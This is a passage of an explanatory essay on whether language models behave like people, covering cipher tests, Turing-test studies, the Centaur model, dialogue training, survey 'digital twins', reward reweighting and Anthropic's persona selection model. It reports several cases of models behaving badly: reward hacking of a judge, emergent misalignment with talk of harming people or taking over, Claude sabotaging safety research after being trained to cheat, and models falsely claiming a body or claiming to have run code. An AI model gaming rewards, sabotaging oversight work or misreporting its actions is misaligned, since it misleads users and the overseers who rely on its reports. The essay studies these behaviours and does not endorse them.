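| Correct output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

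GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages whose letters had been shifted by 1, 3 or 13 places in the alphabet, the three most common shifts online, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. Shifting by 12 is no harder than shifting by 13, but it is much rarer. When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a sentence about a professor who had founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be, that is the question". According to the formula, a model that has almost no idea what a message says will produce whatever text is most probable in general.

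The input mattered less than the output. It made little or no difference in most of the tasks, but it had a large effect when models had to give a public figure's birthday, which they can't work out from the name. This fits the theory, since a model can often apply a method to unfamiliar words but can't recall a date it has never learned.

We would expect someone who can decode rot-13 to manage rot-12, because the method is the same. McCoy and colleagues expect this too, but they didn't test people. They acknowledge that people also find probable sentences easier to process and do better on familiar tasks. A careless human decoder might well write "changed" for "chanted". It is therefore plausible, but unmeasured, that probability affects models and people to different degrees. The drop in accuracy from about 50% to under 3% between neighbouring shifts is the hardest result to imagine in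 a person who understands the cipher.

McCoy and colleagues also argue that tests designed for people can make models look more human than they are. There is usually one right answer but many possible errors, and a test designed for people mainly detects the errors that people make. For example, nobody testing a person's grasp of a cipher would think to compare results on sensible and scrambled messages. The researchers recommend first working out which errors a model's training should produce, and only then asking whether people make them too.

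### Models that reason before they answer

McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its steps so that it could decode ciphers one letter at a time. It made far fewer mistakes, but they still depended on how common the shift was and how probable the answer was. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. In all four tasks studied, it also wrote more tokens when the answer was improbable. A person decoding a shift cipher with pencil and paper would do the same amount of work whether the answer was probable or not.

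These numbers are out of date, because current models are much more capable than o1 and many can run a short program that decodes any shift cipher perfectly. McCoy and colleagues saw the same improvement when GPT-4 ran code. They regard it as support for their argument, because running code replaces next-word prediction with a method that doesn't depend on probability.

Reasoning reduces this kind of unevenness without removing it, according to newer tests by Calderon and colleagues. Switching reasoning on more than halved the share of encoded facts that the leading models couldn't recall reliably. The tests varied the wording of questions about facts, which is a different task from decoding, so they don't establish that recent models still favour probable answers when a rule determines the right one. To find out, researchers would need problems hard enough for current models to get some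 wrong.

### Whose mistake is it?

Language models make some well-known mistakes on simple questions, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounting the r's in "strawberry". They have also given strange answers to altered versions of famous riddles. If asked how a farmer can get one goat across a river, with no wolf or cabbage, a model may describe the several trips that the original puzzle requires. McCoy and colleagues' hypothesis would explain that answer, because the usual solution is very probable text. It might also explain the 9.11 error, since software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9.

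These examples became famous with the models of 2024, and current models may not repeat them. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues still listed all three as things that language models sometimes do, but did not say which models. They also reported a different mistake by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from late 2025. When they asked it, with its reasoning switched on, whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its reply by saying it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true.

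Marks and colleagues argue that mistakes like these need not count against Anthropic's view of the Assistant as a human-like character. They compare such mistakes to a character in a story saying that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed the claim and so been unable to write a better-informed character. The error would count against their view only if it had nothing to do with the character, for example because the author was using the digits to send a coded message. They think a model that miscounts the r's in a word probably doesn't know the number itself, so it can't write a character who does.

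This is a reasonable explanation for some errors, since a character can't be more capable than the model writing it. Marks and colleagues say that their view predicts human-like intentions, and that the model's abilities limit how well it carries them out. But someone who relies on the Assistant's answer is affected by how well it carries out its intentions, as well as by the intentions themselves. So even if the reply is correct, it doesn't defend premise 2, which is about behaviour and not only intentions.

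To test the reply, researchers need to derive predictions from it before they see a mistake. Since all of a model's characters share its limits, a model that can't compare 9.11 with 9.9 should also get the comparison wrong when writing a maths teacher in a short story. If the teacher reliably gets it right and the Assistant doesn't, the model's ability isn't the problem. The model would then have to be portraying the Assistant as someone who is bad at decimals, which would be odd for a character that solves advanced mathematics problems.

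Researchers could also look for the right answer inside the model. McCoy and colleagues found that the models they tested could spell their own tokens. A model that can spell "strawberry" but miscounts its r's has the information it needs, so "the author didn't know" is too simple an explanation. The model may still be unable to count reliably, which would be a different kind of limit. When McCoy and colleagues asked models to count the words in a list, several were most accurate when the answer was a round number such as 30, which is common in text. This suggests that the models were partly guessing a likely number instead of counting.

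The Haiku 4.5 example is harder to blame on ignorance, because the model had written the right answer just before it gave the wrong one. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one as someone who knows the answer and the other as someone who says "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the model to an actor who receives contradictory stage directions. They acknowledge that people on the internet don't often reverse themselves like this over simple facts.

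That explanation could be right, but so could a simpler one. Training may have given the model a habit of starting such replies with "No", whatever character it is writing. If the habit comes from the model's idea of the Assistant, it should weaken when the prompt describes a character who never suspects a trick, and disappear when the model writes a conversation between two accountants. If "No" stays just as likely whoever is speaking, the mistake doesn't come from a character.

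## Models trained or told to act like people

Most of the models compared with people so far were not told to act like them. When researchers do want a model to act like people, they can change one thing at a time to see what the resemblance depends on. For example, they can give the same model two different prompts, or train copies of it on different objectives. If human-level knowledge were enough to produce human-like behaviour, as premise 2 claims, neither change should matter much.

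### Passing for a person in a chat

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which one is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this game with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The interrogator saw both conversations on screen at once and had up to five minutes to choose. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be picked as the person half the time.

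GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B each played with two kinds of prompt. Both kinds told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Both also supplied background information, such as recent news. The second kind added a character to adopt, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. These are the win rates over 1,023 games:

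| System | With the character | Without the character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

GPT-4.5 had the same parameters, and so the same encoded knowledge, with and without the character description. The description probably contained little about young people that the model hadn't already learned, yet it doubled the win rate. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego statement about the study, Bergen suggests that models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

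With the plain prompt, which gave them no character to play, GPT-4.5 won 28% of its games against the students and Llama won 26%. Against the Prolific participants they won 42% and 47%, which was not significantly below half. The students may have been harder to fool because they could ask each other about campus slang and places to have lunch.

A win rate of 73% is odd for a test of resemblance, since a perfect copy of the human players would win only half its games. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a person and how badly it fits their idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be rude. Real people don't always fit interrogators' idea of a person. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that in Jones and Bergen's earlier research, human participants passed as human only 66% of the time.

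Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. But when they chose a player as the human because it didn't know something, they tended to be right. A language model has to hide much of what it knows to win this game, so its knowledge can make it less convincing as a human.

Because five minutes gives people little time to identify a machine, Jones and Bergen repeated the study with 15-minute games and 205 new participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. When told to play the character, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%. ELIZA won 17%. Neither language model played without the character, so the repeat confirms that models can pass but doesn't test the effect of the prompt again.

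Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a version of the game in Finnish in May 2026, using GPT-5.2. They expected the model to fail, because there is much less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. Many participants thought only a person would write colloquial Finnish. They gave this reason for 23 of their interim assessments, only 2 of which were correct.

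To create the character, the researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. The prompt included instructions to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and forgotten details, and to avoid lists, textbook structure and understanding everything too quickly. So a newer model can list many of the ways chatbots differ from people, at least when asked. Bergen's remark might not lead us to expect this. Segersven and Henttonen didn't test GPT-5.2 without the prompt, so we can't tell how much it needed one.

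Their result is also imprecise because there were so few verdicts. Although the model "passed", the result is compatible with judges who can pick out the person about two-thirds of the time. The program also told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed length as a possible clue. Success in one setting may not carry over to another. In an earlier study that Segersven and Henttonen describe, a language model had the slang and factual knowledge of a rock climber but could not talk convincingly about fear.

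### A model trained on people's choices

Training can add behaviour that a model could not produce from a prompt alone. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B further on records of psychology experiments to make a model called Centaur. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and the record lists each choice and its payout.

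The objective was still next-token prediction, but the loss counted only the tokens that recorded a participant's response. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They then tested the model on participants whose records it had not seen:

| Model | Average surprisal per choice (nats) | Equivalent probability of the actual choice |
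|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Llama before this training | 0.58 | 56% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |

The last column converts the surprisal into a geometric average probability. The specialised models are psychologists' mathematical theories, each for a particular kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people weigh risky gains and losses. Centaur predicted choices better than these models in all but one experiment. Llama came close to the specialised models with no special training, so it already encoded a good deal about how people choose, or could infer it from the earlier choices in each record.

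Those earlier choices make the next one easier to predict. Someone who has picked the left machine nine times will probably pick it again, and a model can learn this without being able to behave like a participant itself. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play some of the games alone, seeing only its own earlier choices. In one slot-machine task it scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people. It also tried the less familiar machine about as much as people do, which many language models don't. In another task, some people plan ahead, some repeat choices that were just rewarded, and others mix the two. Centaur's games showed all three approaches.

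Centaur also kept its advantage when the researchers altered the tasks. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships that look for treasure on other planets. On a version with magic carpets instead of spaceships, which was not in the training data, Centaur's surprisal was 0.51 nats, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialised model. Centaur also did better than Llama on a game with three slot machines and on logic questions like those in law school admissions tests, although the training data contained no studies of logical reasoning.

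### When the instructions change

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took multiple-choice questions of the kind Centaur had trained on and changed the instruction to "Please choose option A" (as reported in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). A person would choose A, but Centaur tended to keep giving the answers that suited the original questions. Ding compares Centaur to a student who has prepared too hard for an exam and learned tricks for guessing the answers without understanding the material.

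This is a stricter test than replacing spaceships with magic carpets, which changes the story but not what a sensible player should do. A model that mostly ignored the instructions could still match people in that test. An instruction to choose A changes what everyone should do while leaving the rest of the text the same. Centaur's failure is understandable if participants in its training data were hardly ever told to pick a particular option, since a model could then predict their choices well without learning to look for such an instruction. But the failure does mean that Centaur's resemblance to people depends on the experiment being fairly similar to those in its data.

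*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a similar concern, that Centaur's success may partly reflect what it learned about this dataset. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people think and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even if the data didn't come from people.

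That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a theory of the mind, which Binz and colleagues present as the long-term goal. It doesn't undermine the narrower claim that Centaur behaves like a human in many experiments. It also helps explain the resemblance. If the same method could fit the choices of pigeons or trading software, then Centaur acts like a person because it was trained on people's choices.

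### Predicting a reply and pleasing a judge

Centaur had a single training objective, while *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared two by training copies of one small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on the same conversations. The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues that people wrote. The researchers cut each one off at every turn, which gave about 76,000 examples. In each example, the model had to supply what the next speaker said.

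The first objective used a second language model as a judge. The model in training wrote 16 possible replies, and the judge compared each one with the real reply. It gave up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one for including all the same information. The second objective was to maximize the probability of the real reply, as in pretraining.

The researchers tried each objective with and without letting the model write out some reasoning first. Combining reasoning with the second objective takes an extra step, because the model could reason its way to the real reply by many routes, and nobody can add up the probabilities over all of them. The researchers instead used a lower limit:

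log p(y | x) ≥ average over z of log p(y | x, z)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the real reply, and z is reasoning the model has written. Raising the right-hand side raises the minimum possible value of the left-hand side. In practice, the training rewards reasoning that makes the real reply more probable.

Gandhi and colleagues calculated the average log-probability that each version gave to real replies it had not trained on, where a number closer to zero is better. They also had two people compare 100 of each version's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and choose the more natural and appropriate reply or call a tie. A version that wrote as well as the people in the dataset would win about half the time.

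| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, the best version gave each token of a real reply a probability of about 29%, up from 3% before training. With the judge and reasoning, the probability fell to about 0.004%. Yet the judge's scores rose steadily during training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it.

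The judge-trained versions learned to score well without sounding like people, a problem known as reward hacking. They wrote very long replies, repeated what the other speaker had just said, asked needless questions and put several alternative replies in brackets. The scoring did little to discourage this because it didn't cover style, so a reply with all the right information could be written in a way no person would write and still lose no points. The researchers had considered scoring style too, but left it out because even Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, agreed only modestly with people about it (a correlation of 0.35).

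A better judge might have done less damage. The study's judge was the same small model that was being trained. Gandhi and colleagues report that the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use as the judge. The experiment is strong evidence that this judge was a poor substitute for real replies, but it can't show that every judge would be.

The advantage of reasoning is also uncertain. A difference between 47.25% and 49.75% could easily be chance with 100 examples, although the log-probabilities also show an advantage. The researchers' examples suggest what reasoning might add. In one, a child tells her mother that she is ill. The version without reasoning replied "Maybe you should go to the doctor", as if the child could go alone. The version with reasoning offered to call the doctor and stay at home with her.

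A win rate near 50% on single replies in short written conversations doesn't mean that the model could keep up a human-like conversation for an hour. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct had also already had some post-training as a chatbot, so part of the gain may have come from undoing habits that a base model wouldn't have had.

### Answering surveys in place of people

Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of survey respondents. The simplest method is to describe someone in the prompt, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, and ask the model to answer as that person. The prompt for a digital twin contains much more information, such as a real person's answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of a long interview, and the model has to answer new questions as that person would.

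Such a model could match the average of people's answers, their spread or the answers of particular individuals. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much these three kinds of match can differ. Five people rate their trust in hospitals from 1 to 5, and three models each answer on behalf of all five.

| Invented answers | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with the people |
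|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.41 | |
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | undefined |
| Model B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Model C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.17 | 0.97 |

Model A matches the group's average exactly, but it gives everyone the same answer. Model B matches both the average and the amount of disagreement, but attributes the opinions to the wrong people. Model C overestimates how trusting the group is, yet it is the only one a hospital could use to identify which patients to worry about. A simple error score can hide these differences. Model A's answers are off by an average of 1.2 points per person and Model B's by 1.6, so Model A scores better even though its answers look least like those of a real group.

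Real models often resemble Model A. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), a study of trust in health care, the twins' answers clustered around the middle of the scale and varied less than people's. Their averages were also unreliable. On two questions, the twins expressed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust than people did. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes research that found a similar "machine bias", in which a model's answers to a question vary little and lean strongly one way. The direction changes unpredictably from topic to topic, which makes the bias hard to correct.

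Matching individuals is harder still. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "twins", models given information about a particular person. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no personal information. The researchers registered their plans for all 19 studies in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked the results they wanted.

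Comparisons with larger surveys had similar results. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a comparison with the European Social Survey in which models recovered almost nothing about individuals. How well a model matched the overall results was unrelated to how well it matched individuals. In a comparison with 67,201 respondents from 74 countries in the Global Preference Survey, the match with individuals was consistent but modest. The models reproduced most of the differences between demographic groups, but only about half of the cultural differences.

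Other studies report figures that sound much better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins of people who had given long interviews. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, these twins were 83% as accurate as the participants were when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. This is a sensible standard because a twin shouldn't be expected to be more consistent than the person. The figure was 88% for another set of twins, based on 2,058 Americans who had answered hundreds of questions. Those twins gave the right answer 72% of the time, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time.

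High accuracy and a low correlation can go together. If 80% of people say yes to a question, a model that says yes for everyone is right 80% of the time, even though its answers don't vary from person to person. In the interview study, a model with only demographic information, such as age and sex, reached 74%, so the interviews added nine percentage points. The twins also did worse on economic games, where people make choices with money, than on attitude questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* adds that the interview data are not public, which makes the results hard for others to examine.

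### How constant the knowledge was

Of these cases, the comparison of prompts in the Turing test best separates the effect of knowledge from other influences. GPT-4.5 kept the same parameters when its prompt changed, yet it went from losing most of its games to winning most of them. In the dialogue study, training changed the parameters, but every version began with the same knowledge and learned from the same conversations. Even so, one training objective made the replies more like people's and the other made them less so. The judge-trained versions may have lost some knowledge, but that wouldn't explain their long, repetitive replies.

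Centaur is a less clear case because its extra training both gave it information about how people behave in experiments and made it behave that way, so we can't credit the improvement to the objective alone. A defender of premise 2 could say that Llama didn't encode enough about people before that training. That defence is much harder to make for GPT-4.5, which already encoded enough to pass as a person but usually failed to do so until the prompt gave it a persona.

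When knowledge is roughly constant, then, a model's resemblance to people depends heavily on its prompt and its training objective. The digital twins show that prompts have limits too. A model can sound like an introverted 19-year-old by resembling any of the many people who fit that description, but to answer as Ana, it has to work out what Ana thinks. Her age, her job and even a two-hour interview may not be enough for that.

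## What post-training changes

Post-training changes a model's parameters so that it answers as one character by default in every conversation, whereas a prompt sets a character for only one conversation. Much of this training rewards some replies over others, and a standard formula shows how far a reward can change a model's writing without adding to its knowledge.

### How a reward reweights answers

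In reward-based training, the model writes replies, a scoring system gives each one a number, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a second model that has learned to predict which replies people prefer. A model trained on the score alone may end up writing strange text that happens to score well, as the judge-trained models in Gandhi and colleagues' study did. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

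objective = average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here averaged over the replies that the new model writes. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains, exactly one set of probabilities maximises this objective:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), from the same formula. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse replies and needs no separate reward model.

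Suppose 10% of the people on a forum say that winter is cold because the Earth's axis is tilted, and 90% wrongly say it is because the Earth is farther from the Sun. A base model has learned to answer in the same proportions. Developers then give the tilt answer a reward of 1 and the distance answer a reward of 0, with β at 0.25. Since exp(1/0.25) is about 54.6, the weight of the tilt answer rises from 0.10 to 5.46, while the weight of the distance answer stays at 0.90. Dividing 5.46 by the total, 6.36, gives 86%. The result depends heavily on β:

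| β | Probability of the tilt answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

The model encoded both explanations before this training and still does. If the developers had rewarded the distance answer instead, with β again at 0.25, the probability of the tilt answer would have fallen to about 0.2%. A model with the same knowledge can therefore answer like an astronomer or like someone badly mistaken, depending on which answers developers reward.

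*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a case of Bayes' rule. The base model supplies the initial probabilities, and the reward acts as evidence that updates them. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise describes the ideal result as the original model updated to account for the reward.

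Real training only approximates this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Some developers leave the penalty out, as in the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, an open family of models that Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

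The formula also shows how a mild preference can make a model's writing much less varied. Suppose a base model is equally likely to begin a story with either of two sentences, and the scoring system gives one a reward 0.5 higher than the other. With β at 0.1, the probability of that sentence rises from 50% to over 99%. A group of human writers with the same mild preference would still produce both openings.

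### Rewards for answers that can be checked

For math or programming problems, developers can replace people's preferences with an automatic check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the natural target of such training is the base model with its wrong answers removed. The right answers would keep their original proportions to one another, so a model that could solve a problem in three ways would still use all three.

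Post-training often makes a model stop using some of the correct methods it started with. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the goal of maximising the average reward. A model that always uses one correct method gets the same average reward as a model that uses three, so the reward doesn't preserve the other two. The penalty for moving away from the base model helps prevent this, but only if developers set its weight, β, well.

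It is less clear how often such training teaches new skills. Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on school-level mathematics problems. The base model solved 56% of them in a single attempt, and a version with full post-training for reasoning solved 93%. But with 16 attempts at each problem, every version, including the base model, solved 94 to 97% of them at least once. On these problems, post-training mostly made the model reliable at something it could already do. *Beyond Reasoning* found much the same for factual recall.

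Reweighting has more trouble with an answer that the base model almost never gives. If the chance is one in a million, a reward of 1 with β at 0.25 raises it only to about 1 in 18,000, and in practice the model may never produce the answer during training, so it can't be rewarded. But a long solution is made of steps, and a model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the solution 36% of the time. Whether this counts as a new skill depends partly on how "new skill" is defined.

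Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text. In another, small pretrained models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Reinforcement learning can create skills in other settings, as it did with AlphaZero. AlphaZero began with random parameters and had no human characters to draw on, so nothing in its training would have made it resemble a person.

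### Variety before and after post-training

A base model and its post-trained version share most of their knowledge, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of post-training. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the base Llama 3.1 model and four post-trained versions of it for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, though 7 was the most common. The post-trained versions favoured 7 much more strongly. People picking a random number also tend to choose 7.

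When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at a time, the base model's lists most often contained three repeats, as random lists do. For all the post-trained versions, the most common number of repeats was zero, which should happen by chance in only about one list in 650. People also avoid repeats, because a list with repeats looks less random to them. In both tests, post-training made the model's choices less random and more like those of a person trying to be random. The researchers gave neither test to people, so we can't tell from the results whether the models' habits are as strong as people's or much stronger.

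The researchers also held small poetry contests, in which people compared poems by the base model and two post-trained versions. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and the most pleasant in none. People's overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with how pleasant a poem was and at −0.08 with how original it was. Training on such preferences would favour pleasant poems, which may be why the post-trained versions wrote them.

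Longer fiction allows a direct comparison with human writing. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at several points and had successive versions of an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters continue them. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence, and the researchers measured how much the style varied from story to story:

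| | Human authors | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors did, and its style varied six times as much as theirs. Post-training then overcorrected. Li and colleagues say that the final model was further from human writing on these emotions than the base model was, but their percentages don't support this. The final model was closer than the base model on conflict and surprise, and about equally far off on neutral sentences.

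Their case is stronger on style. Overall, the final model's style was further from the human authors' style, and it varied little with the text the model was continuing. Its continuations of *New Yorker* fiction and of stories from a free self-publishing website were almost the same in style, although the originals differed sharply. The study did not measure whether readers noticed.

Rewards may not be the main cause of this narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. Two versions of Olmo 3 with full post-training kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety, whereas versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93%. The largest loss in a single step, 62%, came when one version learned to imitate about 2.3 million answers written by two other models, a kind of training the reweighting formula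 doesn't cover. The effective number of different stories in each set of 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6 after post-training, but a language model judge still preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Post-training therefore probably improves the story any one person gets, while making stories less varied across many people who make the same request.

### Predicting what people do

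Post-training also affects how well a model predicts people's decisions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round. The researchers gave a model the record of the game so far and compared the probability it assigned to "accept" with what the person did.

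Base models predicted human behavior better than their post-trained counterparts in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. They kept this advantage when both models received identical prompts, and when the prompt asked them to predict what a human would do. But the post-trained models did better on one-round games, by about four to one, on choices between lotteries, by about two to one, and on the first round of longer games.

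Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to act. In a simple game with a stranger, people often do roughly what a textbook recommends. After several rounds they have grudges and reputations, and they may turn down a good offer because the last one was insulting. Post-training rewards replies that people approve of, and people don't always approve of what they themselves do. The study tested how well models predict people's choices, not how the models would play, and a tally of wins doesn't show how large the differences were. Still, the results suggest that when a company makes a model more agreeable, it can also make the model worse at predicting what people do.

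### One character out of many

Reweighting alone doesn't explain why a chatbot might claim to have a body. A Claude model that was running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Probably nobody rewarded it for saying this. According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, pretraining teaches a language model to write many characters, most of them human, and post-training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. If the model builds the Assistant out of human characters, the Assistant will sometimes claim human traits, such as having a body.

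In the formal version of the theory, a base model assigns a probability to each character the Assistant might be, such as a helpful, rude or manipulative one. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence that raises the probability of characters who would have given the rewarded reply and lowers the probability of the others. This resembles the reweighting of answers but has wider effects, because changing the character also changes replies to questions that never came up in training.

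Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the Assistant is 99% likely to be conscientious and 1% likely to be malicious. A conscientious programmer slips a security flaw into a customer's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 60% of the time. If developers train the model on an example in which the Assistant slips in a flaw, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 38% by Bayes' rule. After a second such example, it rises to 97%. If the customer had asked for a flaw, perhaps to teach a class about security, both kinds of programmer would have supplied one, so the example would not change the probability that the Assistant is malicious. A real network changes much more gradually, but it should change in the same direction.

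After researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, a result known as emergent misalignment. This broader misbehaviour did not appear when the researchers used the same code but had the user in the training examples ask for it. Marks and colleagues report the same pattern at Anthropic, where training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research, unless the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat.

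Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States had 38 states. A sceptic could say that training on bad code simply makes everything a model writes worse, without involving a character. That explanation is harder to apply here, because an old bird name isn't a bad answer, and it is connected to the 38 states by the sort of person who would write both.

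### Evidence from inside the models

If the Assistant is built from characters learned in pretraining, its representation in the model's internal states should partly overlap with theirs. A study that Marks and colleagues cite found an "Assistant axis", a direction in these states that reflects how much the current character resembles an AI assistant. The Assistant lies at one end, near helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the states toward the other end, the models no longer seemed to identify as AIs. Post-training did not create this axis, because it also exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who behave like assistants.

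Research on OpenAI's GPT-4o linked emergent misalignment to characters more directly. The researchers found that adjusting a pattern in the model's internal states strengthened or weakened the misbehaviour. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

Two later studies tested parts of the theory. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could detect emotional content equally well in the internal states of base and post-trained models. This supports the claim that post-training reuses what models learned in pretraining, though a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, which contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant. This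 would be expected if a model represents the Assistant and human characters in overlapping ways.

The Assistant's unprompted descriptions of itself as human are weaker evidence. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". But almost everyone who writes about the subject uses those phrases, so the model might have been repeating familiar wording. The blazer is harder to explain this way, and so are the claims OpenAI's o3 sometimes made to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

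Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, and much of their evidence concerns Claude, whose internal states outsiders can't examine. They point out that the evidence from inside models may overstate how often models reuse patterns from pretraining, because those patterns may be easier for researchers to interpret than patterns learned later.

### What the theory needs besides knowledge

The persona selection model is the best current argument for expecting chatbots to behave like people. It applies to the systems most people use, whereas the argument from next-token prediction applies only to base models. It also explains several results that would otherwise be surprising.

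But the theory needs more than knowledge, so it is not a version of premise 2. First, pretraining has to teach the model to write human characters, which requires text by and about people. Second, post-training has to reward behaviour that such a character could plausibly show. Marks and colleagues point out that companies train assistants to converse as a helpful and knowledgeable person would, not to write strange strings that control robotic arms. Third, adapting an existing character during training has to be easier than building something new. Marks and colleagues expect this by analogy with evolution, which tends to adapt existing structures, as when the same forelimb bones became arms, wings and flippers.

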